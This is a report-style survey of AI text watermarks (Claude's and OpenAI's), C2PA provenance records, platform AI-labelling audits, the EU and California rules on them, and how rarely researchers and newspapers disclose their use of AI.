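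People can also use a watermark to mislead others. The same key normally creates and detects a watermark, so a company that published its key to let anyone check text would also let anyone forge its mark. Researchers have designed schemes with a separate public key for checking. Even with those, someone could insert a false accusation into a long passage that Claude wrote, and the passage as a whole would still test positive because most of the signal would remain.

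False positives matter most when a detector checks large numbers of people. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays with a detector that recognises 80% of marked essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If AI wrote 100 of the essays, the detector flags 80 of them and about 9 student-written ones. If AI wrote only 10, the detector flags 8 of them and about 10 student-written ones, so more than half of the accusations are false. A stricter threshold would lead to fewer false accusations but miss more marked essays. Google's detector partly avoids this choice by returning "uncertain" for scores in the middle.

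### Claude's watermark in August 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that every Claude model launched from 2 August would watermark all the text it generated. Users couldn't turn the watermark off. The company did this to comply with EU law, but it applied the watermark worldwide because it did not yet have a lasting way to limit it by region. The method is a version of SynthID-Text.

The reaction was fast and mostly hostile. Thousands of people joined online discussions, and Business Insider reported that some users were cancelling their subscriptions. A tool that supposedly removed the watermark collected more than ten thousand endorsements on the software platform GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Nemecek and colleagues, who describe these events, consider them the largest real-world test so far of how the public responds to AI watermarking.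 Google had used the same method in Gemini for two years with far less attention.

Users' main complaint was that the watermark would make Claude's code worse. Others thought it secretly identified them. Some called it useless because it was so easy to remove, while others objected that they could never remove it. The evidence on editing doesn't fully support either of these last two complaints.

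Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, thought users were right to be upset but had picked the wrong target. In his view, the EU was responding to a threat that never really materialised, and the burden falls mainly on people who use AI properly. The second point is stronger, since a person who polishes an honest letter with Claude has no reason to hide the mark and may face suspicion because of it, while someone determined to deceive can use an unmarked model.

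By early December, Anthropic's help page listed watermarks for 19 models, including several older ones. The company also offers the watermark through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. This is good evidence that a legal duty can get one large provider to mark nearly all of its text within four months.

### Testing the quality complaint

Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text, in its non-distortionary setting, on two open-weight models smaller than Claude, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They couldn't test Claude because nobody outside Anthropic can switch its watermark off for comparison.

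For prose, each model answered 500 open-ended prompts three times: once with the watermark, once without it from the same random starting point, and once without it from a different one. The third answer showed how much two unwatermarked answers differ. The watermark changed perplexity, a measure of how surprising another model finds a text, by an average of 0.3%, well within the margin of error. On Llama, changing the starting point made a larger difference. An AI judge compared answers without knowing which had the watermark and preferred neither kind. Relying on an AI judge is a weakness of the study, since human readers might notice things it missed, but Google's ratings from real users are consistent with its result.

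For code, the models attempted 364 programming problems ten times each.

| Result | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed their tests, with watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Programs that passed their tests, without watermark | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Marked prose recognised at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose recognised at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Marked prose ranked above unmarked prose (chance is 50%) | 78% | 82% |
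| Marked code ranked above unmarked code (chance is 50%) | 55% | 57% |

Llama's loss of 3.1 points is probably real, and its margin of error extends to a loss of slightly more than five points. Gemma showed no loss. Users therefore had some reason to worry about code, but a watermark in this setting has at most a small effect on the code these models write. Uuk (2026) likewise reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts rejected claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

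The more serious problem is that the detector could barely recognise watermarked code. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark. Most were short, and fewer than 1% of those generated with Gemma reached 200 tokens.

The results for prose are also disappointing. At 200 tokens, the length at which the EU code begins to require a watermark, Nemecek and colleagues' detector identified 39% of marked passages while flagging 1% of unmarked ones. At the same false-positive rate, OpenAI reports detecting about 80% of passages with its own watermark at 200 tokens and 95% at 400. These figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's come from passages about psychology, and the company found substantially lower rates for mathematics. Nemecek and colleagues used a simple detector that only averages the scores, while Google's software also includes a trained one. Claude's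 watermark could perform better or worse than either.

### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI had a working text watermark years before it released one. The Decoder reported insiders' claims that it was 99.9% effective with enough text, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that the company was withholding it.

Some of the reasons were commercial. OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users in April 2023, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't, according to the Journal's report, which Willison (2024) quotes. In the same survey, 69% thought that technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations. However, a separate survey that month found that people around the world favoured an AI detection tool by four to one.

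OpenAI's public explanation in August 2024 focused on other risks. Bad actors could easily get around the watermark, and at OpenAI's scale even a low false-positive rate would wrongly flag many texts. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* also quotes the company's concern that a watermark could stigmatise AI as a writing aid for people who aren't native English speakers. This concern is separate from the finding that detectors that look for typical AI style wrongly flag non-native writers more often than others. A watermark detector checks for a key rather than style, so it doesn't automatically share that bias. But if non-native speakers rely on AI more, more of their honest work will carry a watermark.

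On 5 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would introduce a text watermark after all, called textGrain. It planned to add the watermark to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks. Business customers who build on its models can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector, because it may miss watermarks or flag text that has none. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) still describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations".

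The law is the most likely reason for the change, because OpenAI still had doubts about the technology and presented the watermark as a response to the AI Act. A mandate removes much of the commercial objection, since customers in the EU can't avoid watermarks by switching to another law-abiding provider. The objection remains outside the EU, where Claude's text now has a watermark by default but ChatGPT's does not. An article that someone in Canada writes with ChatGPT will usually have no watermark, even if most of its readers are European.

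### What outsiders can check

Nemecek and colleagues group the claims about Claude's watermark by who could determine whether they are true. Tests of SynthID-Text on open models provide evidence about the method, but Anthropic has not disclosed which setting it uses, how strong the watermark is, or when the software omits it.

| Claim | Who can test it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens | Anyone with access to Claude | Outside checks support Anthropic |
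| It doesn't affect quality | Outsiders for the method, but only with Anthropic's help for Claude | No measurable effect on prose, at most a small one on code |
| It survives light editing but not a full rewrite | Outsiders for the method, but only with access to the detector for Claude | True of the method if the passage is long enough |
| It rarely flags people's own writing | Only people with access to the detector | No published error rates for Claude |
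| It can't identify a user | Nobody outside Anthropic | Anthropic's word, and a published method that stores no user information |

Anthropic states that neither the watermark nor its key allows anyone to recover information about a user. This claim is the hardest to settle because a watermark can identify someone without containing a name. If a company gave each customer a different key, it could find out who had generated a passage by trying each key. From the outside, text marked with a thousand keys looks the same as text marked with one. There is no evidence that Anthropic's claim is false, but confirming it would take an independent audit of the keys.

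Access to detectors has improved since Nemecek and colleagues wrote in September. Anthropic now offers its detector privately to regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and some other groups. Researchers with access could measure how often it flags human writing and how quickly editing weakens the watermark. They would learn more from a detector that reports its score than from one that gives only a verdict. To test whether the watermark affects the quality of Claude's answers, they would also need answers to the same prompts with and without it, which Anthropic could easily produce.

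### Which goals a text watermark can serve

Text watermarks do little for readers' right to know. Readers can't see the mark, and both Anthropic and OpenAI keep their text detectors from the public. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Scott Aaronson, who proposed this family of watermarks in 2022 and later left OpenAI, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public still lacked effective detection tools. But given the error rates for short passages, a public detector would also lead to many confident and mistaken accusations.

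Watermarks also do little against fraud. A fraudulent text message is usually too short to carry a reliable watermark, and the sender can choose a model that adds none.

Platforms have a better chance of detecting watermarks because they can examine many posts together. A 25-token post is too short to judge alone, but 40 such posts from one account contain 1,000 tokens. At the 65% green share from the earlier example, their combined score would be about 9.5, far above what chance could produce. A platform could therefore find accounts that automatically post unedited chatbot text, though it would need access to each provider's detector and would miss operators who use unmarked models.

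A watermark can show which company's model processed a text. If Anthropic's description is accurate, it reveals nothing else about the text's source. This limit is deliberate and protects ordinary users' privacy, but a company or government could decide to remove the limit by assigning separate keys to users.

Watermarks may be best suited to filtering AI text out of the training data for new models. Web pages are often long, which makes a watermark easier to detect. A developer who mistakenly discards 1% of human-written pages loses little and accuses nobody of using AI, and can also tolerate missing some AI text. But this use mainly benefits the companies that build the models, and legislators do not usually give it as a reason for requiring watermarks.

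## Provenance labels on social media

Pictures and videos are easier to trace than text because their files can carry a signed record of their origin in an open format that any platform can read. In 2024, Meta, LinkedIn and Google promised to help users recognise AI-generated content, according to statements that Indicator collected. Journalists and academics have since tested how platforms handle marked files.

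### How a Content Credential works

C2PA, the coalition behind the standard, calls the record a manifest or, less technically, a Content Credential. If the generator behind the fake bridge picture supports the standard, the process in C2PA's explainer runs as follows:

1. The generator writes a set of statements about the picture, such as when it was created, which tool created it and whether AI was involved.
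2. It calculates a hash of the picture and adds it to the record. A hash is a short code that comes out differently if even one pixel changes.
3. It signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.
4. It embeds the record in the file.
5. When someone opens the file in software that supports the standard, the software recalculates the hash, compares it with the one in the record, and checks the signature and the signer.

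The last check relies on certificates like those browsers use to confirm that a website is genuine. A certificate authority vouches for the signer, and software can follow the chain of certificates up to an authority it already trusts (C2PA, 2025). A forger can falsely record that a camera took the bridge picture, but can't give that record a trusted signature without obtaining a trusted key or misusing a trusted tool.

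If someone edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed record and keeps the old one inside it. A collage can therefore contain a record for each picture in it. The program checks each picture's record when the user adds the picture. Later viewers usually can't repeat that check because the collage doesn't contain the original files, so they have to rely on the result the program recorded.

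An image watermark is a pattern in the pixels rather than a record attached to the file. Changing one pixel breaks the match between a picture and its hash, but a good watermark survives compression. However, a watermark holds much less information than an attached record, and its detector gives a statistical judgement, while a signature is either valid or not.

With C2PA, a watermark or fingerprint can link a file to a copy of its record in online storage, so software can find the record again after someone has removed it from the file. This works only if the company keeps the copy and the software can read that company's watermark.

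### What a record proves

A valid record proves that nobody has changed the picture since a trusted tool signed it, but it doesn't prove that the scene in the picture happened. Someone could use a camera that signs its pictures to photograph the fake bridge on a screen, and the new picture would have a valid record showing that it was taken with a camera.

Records can also be incomplete. If someone crops a picture in a program that doesn't support the standard and then opens it in one that does, the new record won't list the crop. The second program's signature is still an implicit endorsement of the cropped version.

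The most useful provenance record for AI labels is one that names an AI generator. Such a record is strong evidence that AI was involved, because an honest developer has no reason to make a tool record AI use falsely. But a politician's supporters could run a genuine, embarrassing photograph through an AI editor, then cite the new record to suggest that the photograph is fake.

A missing record proves almost nothing, just like a negative result from a detector. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether to distrust media without Content Credentials, and warns against judging a file purely on whether it has them. C2PA calls the records "tamper-evident", which is more accurate than "tamperproof", the word news reports sometimes use. Software can detect that a record has been altered, but a file whose record has been deleted looks like one that never had a record.

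### Where a file loses its record

The fake bridge picture can lose its provenance record before anyone uploads it if someone takes a screenshot of it or saves a copy in a program that ignores the standard.

The platform then compresses the picture, which changes the pixels slightly, so the original hash no longer matches. If the platform just copied the old record into the new file, the record would fail the check. To preserve the picture's history, the platform has to sign a new record for its own version and keep the old one inside it.

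A platform can read a picture's provenance record and label the post before discarding the record, so stripping the record and failing to label the post are separate failures. A platform that labels the post but strips the record still informs its own users, but anyone who downloads the picture to post it elsewhere gets a copy without the record.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Maastricht University, is the most detailed test of this process. The researchers uploaded marked files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, then downloaded those they could. Most of the original marks were gone, but the signals that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools look for had survived, which is consistent with those tools reading watermarks. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into downloaded files, both as ordinary metadata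 and as a Content Credential. YouTube did so for some files.

### What the law requires of platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the main EU law on labelling by platforms. It requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce systemic risks. Article 35(1)(k) lists labelling as one possible way to do this, by making deepfakes "distinguishable through prominent markings" and giving users an easy way to label such content themselves.

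A platform may use measures other than labels if they are reasonable, proportionate and effective, so failing to label a particular deepfake does not in itself break the law. But the European Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend that platforms label deepfakes clearly and keep the label when users reshare the post. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have also signed an EU code on disinformation that commits them to policies against manipulative uses of AI, including warnings to users and active detection.

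The DSA covers some fakes that the AI Act's labelling duty misses. It applies to manipulated content made with any technique, including a picture faked by hand in Photoshop. The AI Act's exemption for personal use also doesn't release platforms from their duties under the DSA. Someone who posts a fake video of their mayor as a prank doesn't have to label it, but if the video contributes to a systemic risk, the platform is expected to consider labelling it.

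California's rules for platforms are more specific, but they don't apply until 1 January 2027. A law that the governor signed on 30 September 2026 revised them but kept that start date. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) requires a large platform to:

- detect provenance data in the content it distributes;
- show users clearly whether that data identifies the content as AI-generated, substantially altered by AI or recorded by a device such as a camera, and name the AI system or device;
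- let users inspect the data on the platform, through a link or in a download;
- not knowingly strip the data from content that people upload or download, as far as this is technically feasible.

The duty covers social media, search engines, file-sharing services and some messaging services with more than two million monthly users. The definitions are in a companion law, SB 1000, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces. Platforms may ignore marks that don't follow a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. The law names no standard, but C2PA is the obvious candidate. A company's private watermark may fall outside the duty.

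California used to require large AI companies to offer their users a visible label. According to *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, SB 1000 drops that requirement but extends the hidden-mark requirement to generators of any size. More files should carry a mark, but viewers will depend more on platforms to make it visible.

The penalties may be too small to matter to the largest companies. As the act stood in August 2026, the penalty was $5,000 per violation, and each day counted as a separate violation, according to TechInformed. At one violation per day, a platform that ignored the duty for a year would owe about $1.8 million.

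### The first audits

In October 2025, reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora app, confirmed that it had a Content Credential identifying it as AI-generated, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that every platform removed the credential and that only YouTube disclosed anything to viewers. YouTube's notice read "Altered or synthetic content", didn't mention AI, and appeared only to people who opened the video's description.

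A test with one video can't show how often platforms label AI content. It is better evidence about whether they keep provenance records, because all eight platforms removed the video's record. The platforms included services owned by Google, Meta and Microsoft, and all three companies sat on C2PA's steering committee.

Indicator ran a larger test the same month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, while TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its in-app tool.

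In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made using tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. The other four platforms had improved since October.

Whether a post was labeled depended on the tool that made the content, the platform, and the device used to upload it. Some failures began with the tool. Meta, for example, did not seem to add Content Credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai service, although it helps run the coalition that promotes them.

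Both Indicator audits used undisguised files from well-known generators, which are the easiest case for a platform. Even the best platforms failed to label a third of the files.

### The Maastricht study

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested uploads too, but also examined other people's posts. In late August 2026 they used new accounts and 20 search terms to collect 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Fifteen terms, such as "war", "storm", "migrants" and "trump", concerned subjects linked to the risks in the DSA, and the other five, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai", concerned AI itself.

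Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform, and applied the European Commission's definition of a deepfake. At least two people coded every post, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They found 75 deepfakes, 43 of them among the 400 posts from the risk-related searches. Platforms had labeled 14 of those 43 (33%) as AI. The whole sample included fabricated war footage and many AI depictions of politicians.

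Half of the deepfakes with available view counts had at least 160,000 views, and a few had audiences so large that the average was 8 million. Two to four weeks later, only four of the deepfakes in the sample had disappeared, so removal had not made up for the missing labels.

For the upload test, the team used ten AI tools on 21 September to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted the files from an empty account and checked for labels after 24 hours. Because YouTube accepted only the videos, there were 59 uploads in total. The platforms labelled 36 of them (61%).

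| Platform | Test uploads labelled | Posts from risk-related searches with a label | Labels visible without a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 19% | 60% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 11% | 100% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 1% | 100% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 5% | 82% |

Most posts in those searches showed no sign of AI and needed no label, so the middle column does not measure the share of AI posts that were labeled. X's 1% could mean that X misses more AI content or that the searches on X returned less of it.

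Viewers also had to open the post's description to see 40% of the labels on Instagram and 18% on YouTube (last column). A label that takes one or two clicks to find is hard to describe as a "prominent marking", and someone scrolling past a fake is unlikely to look for it.

Missing marks explain only a few of the failures in the upload test. The two files from Luma, one of the ten tools, carried no machine-readable mark. Excluding those two files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%. Only Gemini's files were labelled on every platform. TikTok says it reads C2PA records, but it did not label both OpenAI files, the Runway file or the Adobe image, although C2PA's public checking tool could read the records in all four. YouTube did not label a video from Grok, X's generator.

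The 33% figure for deepfakes is less certain. With only 43 cases, it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The searches also covered only selected topics, so the figure doesn't describe each platform as a whole. And the team counted a post as AI-generated only if they could see clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes.

The study also does not show what Article 50 has achieved. The researchers collected the posts only weeks after the AI Act's duties began, many of the posts predated those duties, and the marking deadline for existing generators was still months away. Rijsbosch and colleagues caution that they did not assess whether any platform had broken the law, because they could not see the platforms' internal systems or the content already removed.

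### What has improved

Instagram has improved the most at labelling files from the main generators. In March 2026 it labelled 15 of 105 test images from Google's, Meta's and OpenAI's tools. In September it labelled all five Maastricht files from the same companies. Five files is a small sample, but Instagram would have been extremely unlikely to label all of them if it had still been labelling one image in seven.

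The other platforms' progress is harder to judge. TikTok labelled three of the five files from those companies, compared with about a third of Indicator's in March, but the difference could easily be due to chance. X did not label the Post's Sora video in October 2025 but labelled another Sora video in September 2026. YouTube was the only platform to disclose the first video, but it missed the second. The two videos came from different versions of Sora, which may partly explain these changes.

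Platforms also depend less than before on users to declare AI content. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite an August 2025 study of AI-run TikTok accounts in which creators had labelled 30% of the posts and TikTok only 1%. In their own data from a year later, creators had applied 37% of the AI labels on TikTok and 42% of those on Instagram, and the platforms had applied most of the rest. The change is useful because people who want to deceive won't declare their fakes, but the two samples are too different to measure how large the change is.

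Platforms have improved much less at preserving records. Most were still stripping Content Credentials in September 2026, almost a year after the Post's test. A label may inform Instagram's users, but when someone saves the picture and sends it to a friend, the friend usually gets a file with no record.

Smaller platforms may be further behind. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, examined the published policies of 40 popular platforms in spring 2025 and found that just over two-thirds had explicit rules on AI content. Only 18 described labelling it, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues. Audits of four or five of the largest platforms therefore probably give too favourable a picture of social media as a whole.

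### Real photographs with AI labels

Platforms can also label too much. In 2024 Meta began adding "Made with AI" to pictures whose metadata indicated the use of AI. Photographers soon complained that the label was appearing on real photographs they had only retouched, for example by removing a small blemish with an AI tool in Photoshop. The metadata correctly recorded the use of AI, but the label wrongly implied that AI had made the whole picture.

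Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info" in July 2024. That September, it moved the label on pictures that AI had edited but not generated into the post's menu. This was fairer to photographers, but it also made real manipulations, such as putting a politician's face on someone else's body, harder to notice. The decision may partly explain why so many of Instagram's labels were still hidden in 2026.

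Content Credentials can support a finer distinction because they can list each edit and identify the ones that used AI. C2PA suggests using them to enforce laws on retouched photographs. TikTok's labels already distinguish "AI-modified" from "AI-generated" in some cases, though users have to tap the label to see which applies. Deciding which edits matter is the difficult part. The same AI tool can remove a speck of dust or a person, and a platform couldn't tell which had happened from a record that lists only the tool.

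None of these audits measured how often platforms label real photographs by mistake, because the test uploads were all AI-generated. A platform that labelled every post would have had a perfect score. In the Maastricht sample, five posts carried an AI label although the researchers found no clear sign of AI in them. Those labels may be errors, or the platforms may have had information the researchers lacked.

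Mistakes are becoming more harmful to the people they affect. On 2 December 2026, Instagram announced that it would stop recommending users who fail to label realistic AI-generated images and videos (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Instagram acknowledged that its systems may make mistakes and will let creators ask for a review. A photographer it wrongly flags could still lose much of their audience while waiting for a review, as Chinese artists can on RedNote.

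### Could the platforms do better?

Rijsbosch and colleagues accept that platforms have a hard task once someone has removed the marks from a file. Software then has to estimate from the content itself whether AI made it, and EU guidance doesn't explain how platforms should handle the resulting errors. But they argue that most of the improvements they recommend are clearly feasible, because at least one large platform has already made each of them:

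- TikTok and X show all their AI labels directly on the post.
- TikTok and Instagram tell viewers whether the creator or the platform added the label.
- TikTok writes its label into the files that people download.
- YouTube lets creators remove a label that rests only on its own detection software, but not one that rests on a more reliable signal such as a Content Credential.

YouTube's rule is a sensible response to Meta's problem because it gives creators more say when the evidence is weaker, but it also lets dishonest creators remove correct labels. In November 2026, X presented test versions of automatic labels that explain why it flagged a post, so that creators can dispute the specific reason (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*).

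The argument from existing practice is convincing for files that still carry a standard mark. Platforms can read a signed record without guessing from the pixels, but they still left 18 of the 52 marked uploads unlabeled. They can't plausibly blame a lack of expertise. TikTok, which missed four files with valid records, had joined C2PA's steering committee that July, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

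The platforms labelled about two-thirds of the marked test files but only a third of the deepfakes that matter most, those from risk-related searches. One likely reason is that many of those deepfakes had no readable mark when their creators uploaded them, either because the creators had removed it or because the generator never added one. The Maastricht team couldn't check this, since the platforms strip most marks before anyone outside can see them. So it is unclear how many of the 29 unlabelled deepfakes the platforms would have caught by reading every standard mark, and how many required better detection software or a human reviewer.

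## Disclosure by those who use AI: researchers, newspapers, creators and political advertisers

When a file reaches a platform without a readable mark, a correct label usually depends on the person who used AI disclosing it. Academic publishing is a good place to test whether people do this when told to, because many journals have required disclosure since 2023 and anyone can search the published papers for a statement.

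### Researchers

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers from 2021 to mid-2025. About 70% of the journals had a policy on authors' use of AI, and nearly all of those allowed AI but required authors to disclose it. Signs of AI writing increased about as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one. He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 (0.1%) disclosed AI help with the writing. In early 2023 only 0.01% of papers had such a disclosure. Two years later the share had reached 0.43%, but they estimated that AI use was about 40 times as common as disclosure, which implies that roughly 17% of papers used AI.

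The estimate of AI use comes from word counts, not from judging individual papers. He and Bu compared the adjectives in abstracts with those typical of human and AI writing, then calculated which mixture of the two fitted best. Suppose "pivotal" appears in 1% of human-written abstracts and 11% of AI-written ones. If it appears in 3% of this month's abstracts, the best fit is 20% AI, because 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%. The actual method fits all the adjectives at once.

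This method can't distinguish a paper that AI drafted from one that AI only polished, and it may misclassify formulaic or non-native English as AI writing. Three other methods showed a similar upward trend, so the increase is more certain than the 17% figure. The comparison between journals is weaker. He and Bu didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so they counted a journal that introduced a rule in late 2024 as having had one all along.

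The 0.1% disclosure rate is probably too low for publishing as a whole. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) found that, in a sample of 12,866 engineering articles, 1.1% of those from 2024 and 3.7% from 2025 disclosed AI help with the writing. The sample included many articles behind subscriptions, while the full texts studied by He and Bu came disproportionately from open-access journals. In Cokyasar's sample, 7.0% of Elsevier's 2025 articles had a disclosure statement, compared with 2.2% at MDPI, 1.4% at IEEE and none at the American Chemical Society. Elsevier asks authors for a separate declaration on generative AI, which probably explains much of the difference.

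Disclosure was also rare at the medical publisher BMJ Group, which has required authors to disclose and describe their AI use since April 2024. Over the next seven months, authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of 25,114 submissions, according to AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*. In surveys, 50% to 76% of researchers say they use AI in their research, but that includes uses unrelated to a particular paper. Similarly, 74% of students at one UK business school did not complete a compulsory AI declaration on their coursework cover sheet, according to *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026).

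The American Association for Cancer Research has a more direct comparison, because it ran a detector on manuscripts submitted to its own journals. Evanko and Di Natale report in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* that the detector flagged 23% of abstracts in 2024, compared with 0.22% of those submitted before ChatGPT's release. If that earlier rate is the false positive rate, about 26 of the 2,749 abstracts flagged in 2024 would be false positives. Fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their AI use, although the publisher required it, according to a Nature report quoted in Price (2025), *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*.

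Even a good detector can't show exactly who broke the rule, because detectors and disclosure statements often capture different uses of AI. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) compared the two in economics working papers. Only about one in eight papers with AI-like prose disclosed AI use, and about one in seven papers that disclosed AI use had AI-like prose. Most of the economists who disclosed AI had used it on their data or code, which doesn't show in an introduction's prose. Some of the papers with AI-like prose may have had only light editing, which many journals don't ask authors to disclose.

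### Conferences where disclosure is common

Computer scientists disclose far more often. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found AI disclosure statements in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, and in 40% of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language technology conference.

ICLR had made disclosure compulsory and threatened to reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use (ICLR, 2025). EMNLP asked about AI use in its submission checklist. Both policies are plausible reasons for the higher disclosure rates, but computer scientists may also be less embarrassed about using AI. Without a similar conference that had no rule, it is hard to tell how much the rules contributed.

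The statements often contain little information. Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 computer scientists, who thought disclosure mattered most when AI had generated data, proposed hypotheses or helped to develop theories. They considered it much less necessary for polishing text. At ICLR, 96.5% of the statements mentioned editing and 2.1% mentioned generating data. Researchers may use AI more for editing, or they may disclose the uses that are easiest to admit.

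The same three-paragraph statement about AI use appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. It contained everything readers say they want, including a promise that the authors took full responsibility, but it's unlikely to describe accurately what 95 unrelated teams did. This is box-ticking, as with English restaurants' calorie labels, but a regulator who only counted statements would treat all 95 as successes.

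### Newspapers

American newspapers mostly decide for themselves whether to tell readers about AI, so they are better evidence of what happens without a mandate. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues used Pangram, a commercial detector, to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram classified 9.1% of the articles as partly or fully AI-generated. The share was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones.

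The team then read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. Seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it and two banned it.

False positives can't explain much of this. The team ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles from before ChatGPT's release, and it flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate, about 190 of the 17,059 flagged news articles would be mistakes, roughly 1%. An independent test found a similar error rate, which is reassuring because some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker. The team also ran a second detector on 500 articles that Pangram had classified as AI-generated, and it classified 78% of them the same way. It is less clear how much AI text Pangram missed.

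It is also unclear how the journalists used AI. Pangram classified 43% of the flagged articles as mixed human and AI writing, which could mean AI wrote several paragraphs or reworded a few. Some AI text comes from the people journalists quote. In one human-written article about a school grant, the AI-like passage was a quotation that someone had probably sent to the reporter.

EU law would let many newspapers leave such articles unlabelled under the editor's exemption if someone had checked the facts. A study suggests that this often doesn't happen. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram classified as fully AI-generated and found at least one fabricated or incorrect claim in 41 of them, compared with 5 of 100 human-written articles.

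### What disclosure costs

People have a good reason to keep quiet about using AI. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which more than 3,000 participants placed less trust in people who disclosed using AI. The participants seemed to regard AI as a less legitimate way to do the work. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) says trust fell whether or not participants already suspected AI use, and *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) notes that it fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. A legal duty to disclose therefore doesn't prevent the loss of trust, at least in the short term. The experiments could not test whether the loss would fade if everyone disclosed for years.

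Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it. Disclosure is therefore the better choice only if exposure is likely enough. For example, if disclosure lowers trust by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 25, a person who cares only about trust does better by concealing AI use as long as the chance of exposure is below 10/25, or 40%.

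Creators think about this risk. LeeYouk interviewed a creator of Instagram finance posts who used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit the layout. The creator had not disclosed these edits and worried that viewers would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past it. Matsubara (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that journals rarely explain how a disclosure affects their assessment of a paper, so researchers may similarly fear a lower score for admitting that AI improved their English.

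Unclear rules give authors another reason not to disclose. Bradford quotes a critic of He and Bu's study who wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing", because nobody has defined where it ends. Ending the exemption would make violations easier to identify, but it would also require disclosure from the many authors who used AI only to correct their grammar.

### A model of who conceals

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models the choices of creators on a platform that requires them to label AI content. Each can avoid AI, use it and disclose it, or use it and conceal it. Some creators' audiences mind AI more than others. Let f be the share of a post's value that remains when it has an AI label. For a war photographer, f might be close to 0, and for someone who makes cartoons of talking cats, it might be close to 1.

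The following numbers are invented, but the formulas are theirs. After the platform's cut, a post earns $100. Making it by hand costs $40 of work, while making an equally good one with AI costs $10. If the platform catches a creator concealing AI, it labels the post, viewers' annoyance at the concealment removes another fifth of the post's remaining value, and the creator pays a penalty P. If d is the chance of detection, the creator's expected profit in dollars is:

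- without AI: 100 − 40 = 60
- with AI, disclosed: 100f − 10
- with AI, concealed: d(80f − P) + (1 − d)100 − 10

For example, suppose a creator's posts keep 70% of their value when labeled, and the creator earns $60 from a post by either avoiding AI or disclosing it. If concealed AI use has a 60% chance of being detected and carries no penalty, concealing it earns $63.60 on average. A penalty above $6 makes concealment the worst choice, because a 60% chance of paying it outweighs the extra $3.60. If the chance of detection is 20%, concealment earns $81.20 before any penalty, so the penalty has to exceed $106, which is more than the post earns.

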